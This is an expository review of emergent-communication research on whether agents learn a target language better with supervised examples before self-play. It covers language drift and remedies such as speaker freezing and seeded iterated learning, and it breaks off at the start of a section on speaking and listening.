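# Supervised learning before self-play in agents that learn to communicate

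## Two ways to teach agents a language

Emergent communication is the study of artificial agents that invent a signalling system because communicating earns them reward. The agents are usually neural networks playing small cooperative games in which one knows something that another needs. The field took its present form in 2016 and 2017, when several groups began using deep reinforcement learning to train agents that exchange discrete symbols. In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Some researchers study the codes that agents invent for clues to how human language arose. Others want agents that can talk with people, and they see an invented code as at best a step towards English.

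Agents can learn a language by imitating people or by practising with other agents. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, asked which should come first, and found that starting with imitation worked better in both of the games they tried. Some people had expected the opposite, for reasons that depend on how these games work and on what each kind of training leaves out.

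### A game with many solutions

Most of the games descend from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees an object, say a blue triangle, and sends a short message to a listener. The listener then picks one of four candidates (a blue triangle, a blue square, a red triangle and a red square), and both agents earn a point only if the pick is right. In another common version, the listener has no candidates and must reconstruct the object property by property. The messages mean nothing at the start, as *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) explains. They acquire meaning over many rounds, as training makes the messages and choices that earned points more likely.

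Suppose the speaker has four words, "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square", and sends two of them each time. That gives 16 possible messages for four objects. A listener who knows the code can choose correctly as long as each object has its own message, and there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 such codes. Only one of them is English. In another, "square square" means the blue triangle. All of them earn full reward, so reward alone does not favor the English one.

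Trained agents do settle on strange codes. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) used photographs of 463 kinds of object and a vocabulary of up to 100 symbols. The listener saw two images and had to point to the one the speaker meant. With one design of speaker, the agents succeeded in 99% of test games while using only two symbols. Such a code has no word for "cat" or "apple", and the agents didn't need one to succeed. Game theorists had long known that such games have many equilibria, arrangements in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In some, the players share a precise language, in others a vague one, and in others they do not communicate at all.

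### What imitation lacks and what practice lacks

In this setting, supervised learning trains an agent to reproduce human examples of language use. Each example pairs a situation with what a person said in it, and training raises the probability that the network gives to the person's words, so the agent follows human usage from the start. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) objected in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* that an agent trained this way picks up the statistical structure of language without learning why language exists, which is to let people coordinate. Such an agent may, for example, describe a triangle accurately but in words that fit the triangle beside it equally well.

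Human examples also take money and time to collect. A fixed set of recordings can be fairly cheap, but it shows only how people respond to other people. Once an agent starts to speak, it makes mistakes that nobody in the recordings made, and a person has to respond to them. The mistakes change as the agent improves, so people have to keep collecting data. Lowe and colleagues gave this as the reason training with a "human in the loop" is expensive, and they cited evidence that methods at the time needed too much data to learn a language that way from scratch.

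In self-play, the agents play the game with each other, without a person. Each update makes a message more likely if it led to more reward than usual and less likely if it led to less. The agents learn to use messages to get something done, and a simulator can supply as many rounds as the computing budget allows. The weakness is that nothing in the procedure refers to human language. This hardly matters in chess or Go, because the rules define winning and a strong move also works against an unfamiliar opponent. But a message in a communication game works only if the partner shares the code, and in self-play the only partner is another agent in training.

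### Language drift

Teaching agents English first and letting them practise afterwards could combine the benefits of both methods. However, an agent's language can move away from human usage while it trains for reward, a problem called language drift.

A speaker and a listener that have learned English from human examples might then practise on three objects: a blue triangle, a red triangle and a red square. Only one of them is blue, so the listener can find it from the word "blue" and may come to ignore whatever follows. The speaker would then earn as many points for "blue square" as for "blue triangle", and after enough rounds it may say "blue square" every time. A person who hears this would look for an object that isn't there.

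Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) explained in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that agents trained only to complete a task have no incentive to preserve the language they started with, and they adapt to each other instead.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), an early and much-cited example, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, and the full set was worth 10 points to each. The researchers first collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too readily. Against people, it averaged 4.7 points and they averaged 5.8.

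The researchers then let the imitator practise for reward. When they updated both bargaining partners, the agents' language diverged from human language. To counter this, they froze the partner, so that the learner negotiated with a network whose English did not change after its training on human examples. They also inserted one supervised update after every four reward updates. With both changes, the trained agent beat the frozen imitator by 7.1 points to 4.2.

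The same agent did worse against people. It averaged 4.3 points, less than the plain imitator, because more of its negotiations ended without a deal. On the deals it did close, it scored slightly more than the imitator (6.4 points against 6.2). Lewis and colleagues observed that agents trained for reward tended to repeat a demand in new words, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. This problem is more with tactics than with wording, but it has a similar source, because agents adapt to whatever they practise with.

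### Inventing a language first and translating it later

The bargaining agents learned from people before they practised. Many emergent communication researchers of those years planned to do the reverse. Agents would start with no language and develop one because they needed to cooperate, and researchers would then connect it to a human language. Part of the appeal was that if agents could learn from practice how to refer to things and combine words, they might need only a modest number of human examples to learn the vocabulary.

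Some early results were encouraging. Mordatch and Abbeel put agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with goals such as sending another agent to a landmark, and the agents developed codes with separate symbols for landmarks, actions and agents. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to tie the code to English by having the speaker alternate between playing the game and learning to label images with human words. People then matched messages to the right image 68% of the time, according to a review by Brandizzi (2023), *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*. That experiment already mixed the two kinds of training instead of leaving translation until the end. Most papers left the step from invented code to human language for future work.

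*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) reported pilot experiments in which agents learned efficient codes whose meanings did not necessarily match those of natural language. It concluded that grounding the codes in human language would be crucial.

The fullest statement of the doubts came from Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Their game had 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One agent had to find out two properties of a hidden object by asking the other, over two rounds of one-symbol questions and answers. The agents solved the game almost perfectly on the objects they had trained on, whatever the conditions. The researchers then looked at how the codes worked and tested them on objects held back from training:

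| Condition | What the agents did | Both properties right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a codebook, with pairs of symbols for each whole object | 25.6% |
| 3 question symbols, 12 answer symbols | The answerer responded to the question, but its symbols changed meaning between rounds | 38.5% |
| 3 question symbols, 4 answer symbols, and an answerer with no memory of earlier rounds | Each question symbol stood for one property, and each answer symbol had a fixed meaning for that property | 74.4% |

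Only the last code was compositional, meaning that the agents built messages from parts that each had a stable meaning, as English does with "blue" and "triangle". It appeared because the researchers had removed the alternatives. Mordatch and Abbeel had needed to apply similar pressure by penalizing large vocabularies.

Translating a compositional code takes an entry for each word, but translating a codebook takes one for each object, so with a codebook the human examples save very little. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that agents learn to describe new combinations when the range of inputs is large enough, and that their success at this has no correlation with how compositional their code is. So agents can describe new combinations well in a code that can't be translated word by word. The researchers also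 found that new learners pick up a code more easily the more compositional it is, so the original plan may still work if agents develop such a code.

The 2024 review listed communication with humans among the field's most often cited applications but found that few papers had experimented with it directly.

### Two constraints on one language

Lowe and colleagues call the language they want the agents to learn the target language, or L\*. They define a language as a set of valid messages and a rule that links observations to messages. L\* would usually be a natural language such as English, though experiments can use an artificial code instead. The researchers have examples of experts playing the game using L\*, and they aim to train an agent that earns high reward with an expert partner, including in situations that the examples do not cover.

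L\* is consistent with the experts' examples. The paper also assumes that agents can use L\* to earn high reward, which rules out tasks for which human language is a poor tool. It loosely describes the search for L\* as a constrained optimisation problem, where the goal is to find a language that satisfies both conditions. Supervised learning enforces consistency with the examples, and self-play enforces high reward.

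A simple game shows how the two conditions can help each other. Suppose there are four colours and four words, and each message is one word. Full reward requires a different word for each colour, which allows 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes. Human examples for blue, red and green, but not yellow, allow four codes, since the speaker might call yellow by any of the four words, including one already in use. Only the unused word earns full reward, so the two conditions together leave one code, and the agents learn the human word for yellow without seeing an example of it. With examples for only two colours, two codes would remain, and both would earn full reward. The 2020 paper argues that in realistic games, too, many different ways of playing satisfy both conditions, and that fewer do as the examples increase.

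Self-play carries a risk of drift, but it is still worth using if it helps agents learn the language better from the same number of human examples. The aim is to impose both conditions with as few examples as possible, which depends partly on the order of training.

The same five researchers, Gupta, Lowe and colleagues, described an earlier version of the approach in a 2019 workshop paper, *Seeded self-play for language learning*. Their larger aim was to train a listener on many groups of agents, each with its own code, so that it would learn the next code quickly. To produce the groups, they trained agents on a small set of examples, the seed, and then alternated between self-play and further imitation to keep the language from diverging. In a simple signalling game with an artificial target language, a listener trained on these groups needed about 20 examples to learn the language, while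 one trained from scratch needed 150.

The workshop paper abbreviated "seeded self-play" to S2P. In the 2020 paper, S2P stands for "supervised self-play" and covers every method that combines supervised and self-play updates, including the one that starts with self-play and ends with supervision. That paper calls the supervised-first order "sup2sp". Many readers confuse S2P with this order, taking it to mean "supervised, then self-play".

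Lu and colleagues narrowed the term differently, using it for agents that train on both objectives at every step. Their loss was the self-play loss plus α times the supervised loss, where α sets the weight of the human examples, although their expansion of the term, "Supervised-2-selfPlay", suggests that one stage follows the other. Their sequel, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, defined S2P by that formula, and Brandizzi likewise writes of "the S2P loss". The sequel reports that S2P agents lost their English late in training. Those agents were still training on human examples at every step, so the result does not describe agents that finished supervised learning before starting self-play.

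## The 2020 experiments on training order

Lowe and colleagues tested whether a listener learns more from a limited number of expert examples when the examples come before self-play or after it. They compared the two orders in two games, one with an artificial target language and one with English.

### The two games

In the object reconstruction game, an object has six properties, such as colour and shape, and each property has ten possible types, such as blue or triangle. That makes a million different objects. The speaker sees one of them and sends six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the listener has to name the right type for all six properties. The game simplifies the one that Kottur and colleagues used by replacing two rounds of questions with a single message, but it has far more objects than the 64 in their game.

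A program generates the target language, which has one word for each type of each property, so a message just lists the object's six types. Gupta and colleagues had explained in their workshop paper that generating the language lets them test without people and try ideas much faster, although they did not expect this approach to work in more complex environments.

The image game comes from *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017), in which agents with different native languages learned to translate by describing pictures to each other. The speaker describes a photograph, and the listener has to find it among nine others. The 2020 researchers chose those nine at random, so a guess is right 10% of the time. The speaker never sees them and can't tailor the description to them. The game uses real English, but simplified, from captions that people wrote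 for two public collections of photographs. The vocabulary has 100 words, messages have at most 15 words, and the researchers discarded a caption only if more than 30% of its words were outside the vocabulary.

To choose a photograph, the listener turns the message and each of the ten images into lists of numbers and compares them. If *e*ₖ is the mean squared difference between the message and image *k*, the listener gives that image the probability

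exp(1/*e*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(1/*e*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ten images. Training raises the probability of the right one. The listener learns by this same rule in supervised learning and in self-play, and the only difference is whether the message is a person's caption or the other agent's description.

The speaker learns to predict each word of the human caption during supervised learning, and learns from the listener's errors during self-play. The usual way to learn from those errors is to calculate how a tiny change in the speaker would affect the listener, but this doesn't work here because each word in a message either changes completely or stays the same. The researchers instead used an approximation called straight-through Gumbel-softmax, in which the speaker sends whole words but is updated as if each word were a blend of several. Lee and colleagues had found that agents learned much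 more slowly with REINFORCE, a standard method that relies on trial and error.

In both games, the score is the trained listener's success with an expert speaker of the target language, on objects or photographs not in the training examples. Two agents whose private code worked perfectly between them would therefore score badly. Lowe and colleagues trained only listeners for this test and left speakers to future work, although they thought the approach would work equally well for speakers.

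### The best time to use the examples

In the self-play-first order, the agents trained by self-play until they stopped improving, then learned from the expert examples. In the supervised-first order, they learned from the examples before starting self-play. The researchers also tried mixtures, in which the agents used some of the examples alongside self-play and the rest in a final round of supervised learning.

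For the object game, Lowe and colleagues counted the total examples the listener needed to reach 95% test accuracy. For the image game, they fixed the total at 10,000 examples and compared accuracy. In both games, training on all the examples before self-play gave the best result. They describe the reduction in examples for the object game as drastic, but show its size only in a graph.

They admitted that the finding may look like common sense, but it surprised them. In the PhD thesis *Learning and evaluating neural network models for human-machine communication*, Lowe (2020) recalled that an unwritten consensus among many researchers had favored the opposite order. Lowe had shared this view when starting work on the paper.

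The thesis reports the same comparison but gives the supervised-first agents the name of the alternating schedule, in which supervised updates resume after each period of self-play. Lowe and colleagues also used alternating schedules for both games in the example commands released with their code, and they explain in a footnote to the paper that they adopted this schedule because self-play undid some of the earlier learning. The comparison is therefore good evidence for training on supervised examples before self-play, but it doesn't show that agents can do without them afterwards.

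As a benchmark for the object game, the researchers estimated how few examples an ideal learner would need if it knew that each type had its own word and if someone chose the most informative examples possible. The learner has to match 60 words with 60 types. Each example shows six words and six types, but not which word belongs to which type.

1. Nine objects with no types in common sort 54 of the words into nine groups of six. The six unused words make a tenth group.
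2. Five more objects, each combining types from six different groups, are meant to separate the words within the groups.

This gives a theoretical minimum of 14 examples. However, the second step seems to need more than five messages, which contain only 30 words in total. A learner has to identify 50 words, five in each of ten groups, before it can infer the sixth word in each group. Without help from word order, 14 examples would not be enough, so the number is better treated as a rough benchmark than as a proven minimum.

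### Useful codes are hard to discover

Lowe and colleagues offer three explanations for why the examples should come first. One is that agents starting from nothing have trouble inventing any useful code.

An untrained speaker picks its words more or less at random. The listener can learn nothing from them, so it does best to ignore them and guess. The speaker then gains nothing by choosing its words more carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. To escape it, the agents need some luck: the speaker must use a word fairly consistently for some object while the listener happens to respond to that word, often enough for training to strengthen both habits. Seed data gives the agents a working code from the start.

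This difficulty is well known. *Learning to ground multiagent communication with autoencoders* notes that agents perform poorly even in simple communication tasks when each one learns independently. Lowe and colleagues discussed the problem only briefly, and it probably explains only part of their result. In their workshop paper, Gupta and colleagues had suggested avoiding it by seeding the agents with human demonstrations or by passing the listener's errors back through the message to the speaker. The agents in the image game used the second method in either order of training. In the simplest game that the 2020 researchers tried, agents starting from scratch consistently invented a code that worked, yet supervised learning afterwards still went wrong.

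### Invented codes differ from human language

Even when agents invent a working code, it may be little help in learning the target language. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Tallec and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning in signalling games tend to develop languages with undesirable properties. Lowe and colleagues speculate that artificial codes and human languages develop under different pressures.

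They support this explanation with a result from the object game, where combining supervised learning with self-play did better than supervised learning alone only once the seed contained 17 examples. They suggest that with fewer examples, the agents' languages were too far from the target for self-play to help.

In the image game, they also trained one population of 50 agents with 1,000 seed examples and another with 10,000, and then trained a single listener on each population. Both listeners did well with agents from their own population that they had not trained with, but the listener trained on the second population did significantly better with an expert speaker of English. So a population can share a language that works well among its members but is still some way from English, and more seed data brings it closer.

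This is weaker evidence about the order of training, because both populations started with supervised learning and agents with ten times as many captions would probably learn more English anyway.

### Later supervision can break a working code

Lowe and colleagues tested whether the problem is just that agents invent the wrong kind of language, in which case better games would lead them to a more human one. They wrote the languages themselves instead of having agents invent them.

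The researchers call the test "perfect emergent communication". A program produced 50 languages for the object game with the same structure as the target language. Each had one word for each type, and the languages differed only in which word they assigned to each type and in the order of the properties. The researchers trained a listener on these languages and then gave it examples of the target language. They compared it with a listener trained on 50 agents that had learned from target examples before self-play. The listener trained on the invented languages still needed three times as many examples as the other listener to reach 95% accuracy.

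To find out why, the researchers shrank the game to one property with ten types and ten words. Suppose the property is colour and the expert uses the ordinary English word for each colour. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to give each colour its own word, and the agents can earn full reward with any of them.

In the supervised-first order, the agents might begin with examples of "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow". Six words and six colours remain, and self-play rewards the agents for giving each remaining colour its own word, which they can do in 6! = 720 ways. The agents finish with a code that solves the game and agrees with all the examples. Lowe and colleagues describe this as self-play filling in the gaps.

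It may not have filled them in correctly, though. Only one of the 720 codes is the expert's, and all of them earn the full reward, so reward does not favor the expert's code over the others. If the agents settled on a code at random, they would on average match the expert on one of the six remaining words. The listener would then understand its partner on all ten words but the expert on only about five. More examples quickly reduce the number of possible codes, to two with eight known words and one with nine.

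When self-play comes first, the agents invent a complete code, which might use "red" for brown and "brown" for red. This code works until training on the expert examples teaches the listener that "red" means red. None of the examples contains the word "brown", so the listener still takes "brown" to mean red too. It now has two words for red and none for brown. The same can happen with the other three words in the examples.

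The researchers found that after supervised learning, different words referred to the same type, and the agents could no longer solve the game they had solved before. If the invented code is random and training changes only the four words in the examples, the code has a 1 in 210 chance (4! × 6! / 10!) of staying one-to-one, because those four words must already have stood for the same four colours in some order.

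| Order of training | Code after the first stage | Code after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised first | Four correct words, six undecided | Four correct words and six others with a separate colour each |
| Self-play first | Ten words with a separate colour each, mostly wrong | Four correct words and six others that may duplicate their colours |

In this case, an invented code is worse than no code, because the listener has to unlearn it and the examples cover only part of it. Training with self-play first also ends with the corrections, leaving no further practice to remove the duplicates.

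This explanation has the most direct evidence of the three, but it depends on how the agents learn from the examples. A listener that had met 50 languages with the same structure could in principle work out that each type has its own word. It could then treat every new example as information about the whole language. On learning that "red" means red, for instance, it would conclude that "brown" means something else. Lowe and colleagues noted that the methods of the time did not do this and suggested Bayesian techniques, which would start with a range of possible languages and rule some out as examples came in.

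The preliminary experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that a listener can learn something about a language's structure in advance. After meta-learning (training to pick up new languages quickly) on program-written languages, a listener needed 60 examples to learn a new one. An untrained listener needed 150, and one that had practised with agents seeded with examples of the new language needed 20.

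### Fifty agents distilled into one

Many codes can satisfy both the examples and the reward, so agents with identical training can end up with different codes. To measure the differences, Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on the image game with 10,000 examples, changing only the random starting values of their networks. The agents often disagreed about which photograph a message described. They also did better with some partners than with others, and slightly better with the partner they had trained with.

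The researchers used this variety in a method they call population-based S2P. They train a population of agents in the usual way, then train one new agent, the student, to reproduce the population's predictions, a step known as policy distillation. One plausible reason this helps is that the agents share the English in the seed data but each has its own quirks, which partly cancel out. The method needs far more computing but no more human examples.

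In the image game, the researchers compared the student distilled from the population with simpler methods, using 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Single agents trained with both supervised learning and self-play beat agents trained with supervised learning alone, and the student beat the single agents by a significant margin. An ensemble that keeps all 50 agents and takes a majority vote on each photograph did significantly better still, but it takes much more compute to run. The gap between the ensemble and the student suggests that distillation loses some of what the population learned.

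Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) later argued in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* that random starting values are a poor source of variety. With enough training, they suggested, the initial differences fade and the agents settle on the same conventions. They criticized fixed populations in general, especially the earlier meta-learning work, which they said succeeded only with toy languages. They instead build the population step by step. A listener trains with every speaker in the current collection, the newest speaker then trains with that listener, and the result joins the collection.

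The 50 agents in the 2020 image game had not all converged, so the criticism does not fully apply to them. But agents can differ in ways that teach a student little about how people talk, and Gupta and colleagues thought fixed populations lacked useful variety.

### What the games leave out

Both games end after one message and one answer. Lowe and colleagues listed this as a limitation, since the agents never have to plan over several steps or deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. The listener also can't ask what the speaker meant. Lowe added in the thesis that the experiments train only a listener, while a useful agent generally has to speak as well, and that the image game is fairly different from an interactive conversation with a person.

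The agents also began with no knowledge of language beyond the game's examples. By 2020, researchers could train a model on large amounts of text from the internet before teaching it a task, and Lowe and colleagues listed the lack of this pretraining as another limit. A model that already knows English doesn't need captions to learn what "brown" means, and Lowe wrote that it was unclear how much self-play would help such a model.

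## Why language can still drift after supervised learning

Lowe and colleagues also found that, in the image game, agents that learned from human captions and then trained only by self-play scored much worse with an English speaker than agents on the other schedules they compared. Those schedules all kept returning to the captions. So agents can lose some of their English once the supervision stops.

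### Going back to the captions

For the alternating schedule, the researchers followed the initial supervised stage with rounds of up to 50 self-play updates and up to 70 supervised ones. Random mixing has no separate first stage. Before each update, the program chooses at random between the two kinds of training, and the researchers set the chance of training on captions to 75%.

Speaker freezing follows the alternating schedule, except that the speaker stops learning after the initial supervised stage. From then on, only the listener changes, so the speaker's English can't drift. In 2020, Lowe and colleagues adapted the idea from Lewis and colleagues, who had frozen the learner's partner instead. Agents with a permanently frozen speaker did poorly in self-play, so Lowe and colleagues also tried freezing the speaker at random, about half of the time.

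Freezing slightly improved performance with the English speaker, perhaps because it limited the drift in each round of self-play. But the differences among these schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubted that the same ranking would hold elsewhere. The results support returning to the captions much more strongly than they support any particular schedule.

The researchers also followed the alternating agents through training, plotting their success in self-play against their performance on the target language. The line zigzags because most rounds of self-play lower performance on the target language, and the next supervised round usually raises it above its earlier level. Agents that end with a long period of self-play finish training while that performance is falling.

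Lowe and colleagues conclude that self-play acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Over many rounds, alternating between self-play and captions brings the agents closer to a language that both earns reward and matches the examples. This is consistent with the zigzag and with the earlier finding that agents with both kinds of training beat agents trained on captions alone. But they reported no comparison with ordinary regularisers such as random noise, so some of the benefit could come from disturbing the network rather than from practising communication.

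### Speakers that people could not understand

Lowe and colleagues tested only listeners. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested whether people can understand a speaker after self-play. Their speaker saw two cartoon scenes and had to describe one so that the listener could pick it out. The scenes came from a collection of 10,000, each with about six human captions. Most of the scenes are about two children called Mike and Jenny.

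In the harder version of the test, the two scenes looked alike. People picked the right scene 81% of the time when they read a randomly chosen human caption, and 97% of the time when another person had chosen the caption while looking at both scenes, so a speaker could do better than ordinary captioning.

The researchers then collected 400 human judgements for each trained speaker, enough that chance would typically move a score by about two points. A random guess is right half the time.

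| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, starting from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for leaving the original language | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, with little weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Captions and reward together, with equal weight | 90% | 69% |
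| Captions, then reward used only to choose among captions | 83% | 86% |

The third row shows the supervised-first order. Reward training made the speaker 5 points better with its partner and 16 points worse with people. The penalty, which grows as the speaker's word probabilities move away from those of the original captioning network, recovered less than half of that drop. Training on captions throughout did about as well as the penalty, and giving the captions more weight did not make the speaker easier for people to understand.

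The most successful speaker in the table never changes its captioning network after supervised learning. The network proposes 20 captions, and a separate component, the only part of the speaker that learns from reward, chooses one. It scores each caption by multiplying two probabilities:

p(right scene | caption, both scenes) × p(caption | right scene).

Each caption gets two scores. The first is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after reading the caption, which is low if the caption fits both scenes. The second is how likely the captioning network was to produce that caption, which is low if the sentence is odd.

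This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reranking. The reward-trained speaker in the third row received only the scene it had to describe, while the reranker received both, so part of the reranker's advantage comes from the extra information. The fall from 78% to 62% doesn't have this problem, because neither of those speakers received the second scene. People judged those two speakers in different sessions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points.

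### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divided language drift into three types, including structural and semantic drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. After reward training without the penalty, one message began "it is camping camping" and repeated the last word many more times. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Programs can detect structural drift by checking how probable a message is as English, and semantic drift by checking how probable it is as a description of the picture. The captioning network's messages had an average log probability of about −9 as English. This fell to −442 after reward training without the penalty, but only to −12 with it.

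Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because the message may be grammatical and true, but a person understands it differently from the agent's partner. In one test, the partner had to choose between two scenes based on the message "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. A person could only guess, but the partner chose correctly. The two agents had learned together, and the sentence had apparently come to carry some extra meaning for them, such as that Mike's hat was yellow or that the picture was slightly darker.

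To find out whether this can happen without the other types of drift, the researchers took away the speaker's ability to write. It could only choose among captions that people had written for the right scene, so every message was fluent and accurate. The researchers then let reward change more and more of the two agents:

| Parts of the agents that reward could change | Success with training partner | Success with people |
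|---|---|---|
| The component that chooses a caption | 88% | 92% |
| That component and the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| That component and both agents' vision networks | 96% | 88% |

As more of the agents could adapt, they understood each other better, but people understood the speaker slightly less well. The drop was four points in total, and no check on grammar or accuracy could have detected it.

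People also develop private conventions, which psychologists call conceptual pacts. In the reference games of *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), human pairs shortened their descriptions over time and reused wording specific to the pair. Pairs of multimodal language models succeeded without doing this, and their wording overlapped just as much when the researchers removed the shared history. Two models can therefore coordinate without a pact, which fits the view that joint training produced the pact about Mike's hat.

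If drift comes from two agents adapting to each other, one remedy is to keep the listener fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions that distinguished the two scenes, froze it, and used it to reward new speakers. People understood the penalised speaker 75% of the time, up from 69% but still below the 78% for a speaker trained only on captions. The speaker trained on captions and reward together, with little weight on the captions, did no better (68%, compared with 71% before).

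In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) also froze the listener while training a speaker to summarise passages. They note that this largely prevents changes in meaning, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical oddities in the listener's behaviour. The bargaining agents exploited such a weakness when they learned to repeat their demands to a frozen partner.

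### English between French and German

Researchers can't ask people to test a speaker after every few updates. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which a program can measure drift at any point in training. One agent translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. Each agent first learns its language pair from human translations of TED talks. They then train together on picture captions.

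The first agent's reward is the log probability that the second agent gives to the correct German caption. No part of this reward depends on the English in between, and the second agent learns to produce the right German from whatever the first one sends. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses training in which the reward likewise does not depend on the wording of a language model's reasoning.

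The researchers kept English versions of the captions for testing. They scored both languages with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation. Practice raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4.

The English got worse in several ways. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" to the end, yet the German translation still described an older man in black looking at the table. In another run, the first agent wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions that mentioned a child, although no training example had connected the two words. The second agent translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for child.

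Other results in the same paper suggest that the agents did not have to give up English to do well in German. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, the German score reached 22.4, about three-quarters of the improvement, with no loss of English. They also tried adding two terms to the reward, the probability of the English message according to a language model and a measure of how well the message matched the picture. With both, German rose to 28.1, higher than with reward for German alone, and English fell only to 24.8.

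A language model can give a high score to any fluent sentence, even one about democracy when the picture shows elephants, so the picture term ties the message to its subject. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two terms together keep the agents within a smaller and more stable range of possible languages, which would explain why the German improved as well. However, the method needs a second trained model and a picture for every sentence.

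### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would work without pictures or further human examples. They borrowed an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns from a limited number of examples produced by the one before, and regular patterns survive this better than exceptions do, because a learner can work them out from a few cases. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with agents that have already learned from human translations and repeats these steps:

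1. Copy the current pair of agents, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Let the teachers practise together for reward. In the translation game this took 4,000 updates.
3. Have the first teacher translate French captions into English, and train the first student to imitate the results for 200 updates.
4. Hold that student's English fixed while the second student learns to translate it into German, for 300 updates.
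5. Return to the first step with the updated students.

The imitation stage is deliberately short so that the student will pick up changes that appear throughout the teacher's language but miss many of its oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

The researchers compared the method with unprotected training and with agents that trained on reward and human translations at every step. This table gives the BLEU scores for each method at the point where its German was best:

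| Training after the supervised stage | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Reward, with the first agent frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Reward for both agents | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Reward plus human translations, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Reward plus human translations, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Reward plus human translations, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

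Training on reward alone raised the German score by more than 11 points. Lu and colleagues report that the English score fell by 10.2 points in their main discussion, but the scores in the table imply a loss of almost 15. Either figure represents severe drift. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

Seeded iterated learning preserved the average quality of the agents' English, but this is a modest achievement because that English was poor to begin with. The agents also still failed on rare words. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the original agent wrote "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, the message was "a man that the datawall of the datad".

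Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English translations. The volunteers clearly liked the unprotected agent's English least. There were too few comparisons to tell whether they preferred the original agent, the one trained with seeded iterated learning, or the one that continued training on human translations.

Seeded iterated learning protected the agents' English only while it was in use. In a further test, the researchers ran it for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and then switched to ordinary reward training. Each time, the English score began to drop sharply as soon as they switched, while the German kept improving.

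### A late collapse

In the table, training on human translations with a weight of 1 looks nearly as good as seeded iterated learning. When Lu and colleagues trained such agents for longer in a follow-up paper, the agents' English collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps. A larger weight on the human translations delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared the gradients from the two kinds of training. A gradient is the direction in which a training method would change the network's internal settings. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. Early in training, the cosine stayed near zero, so learning to help the German translator and learning to imitate people hardly interfered with each other. It turned negative around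 the time the English collapsed.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the two sets of data were training the network in conflicting directions, because the human translations came from TED talks and the game used picture captions. They admit that the mechanism is unclear. Drift could also have caused the conflict, because once an agent's English has drifted for some other reason, training on human examples will oppose the changes that reward encourages. If the mismatch causes drift, agents that return to examples from their own game, like the captions that Lowe and colleagues used, should be less at risk.

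The sequel combines the two safeguards. The teachers train on reward and human translations together, and the students only imitate the teachers, so no student has to follow two conflicting gradients. These agents matched the German scores of the other protected methods, finished with the best English BLEU score and did not collapse. They also gave human translations a higher probability than agents from plain seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than agents that trained on human translations directly. A simpler combination, which added human translations to the material that the students imitate, was unstable and never did as well.

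## Whether the result holds for other tasks and for language models

Most of the agents described so far only spoke or only listened, but an agent that talks with people has to do both. Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, tested whether an agent that learns one role from a teacher can learn the other by practising alone.

### Learning to speak and to listen

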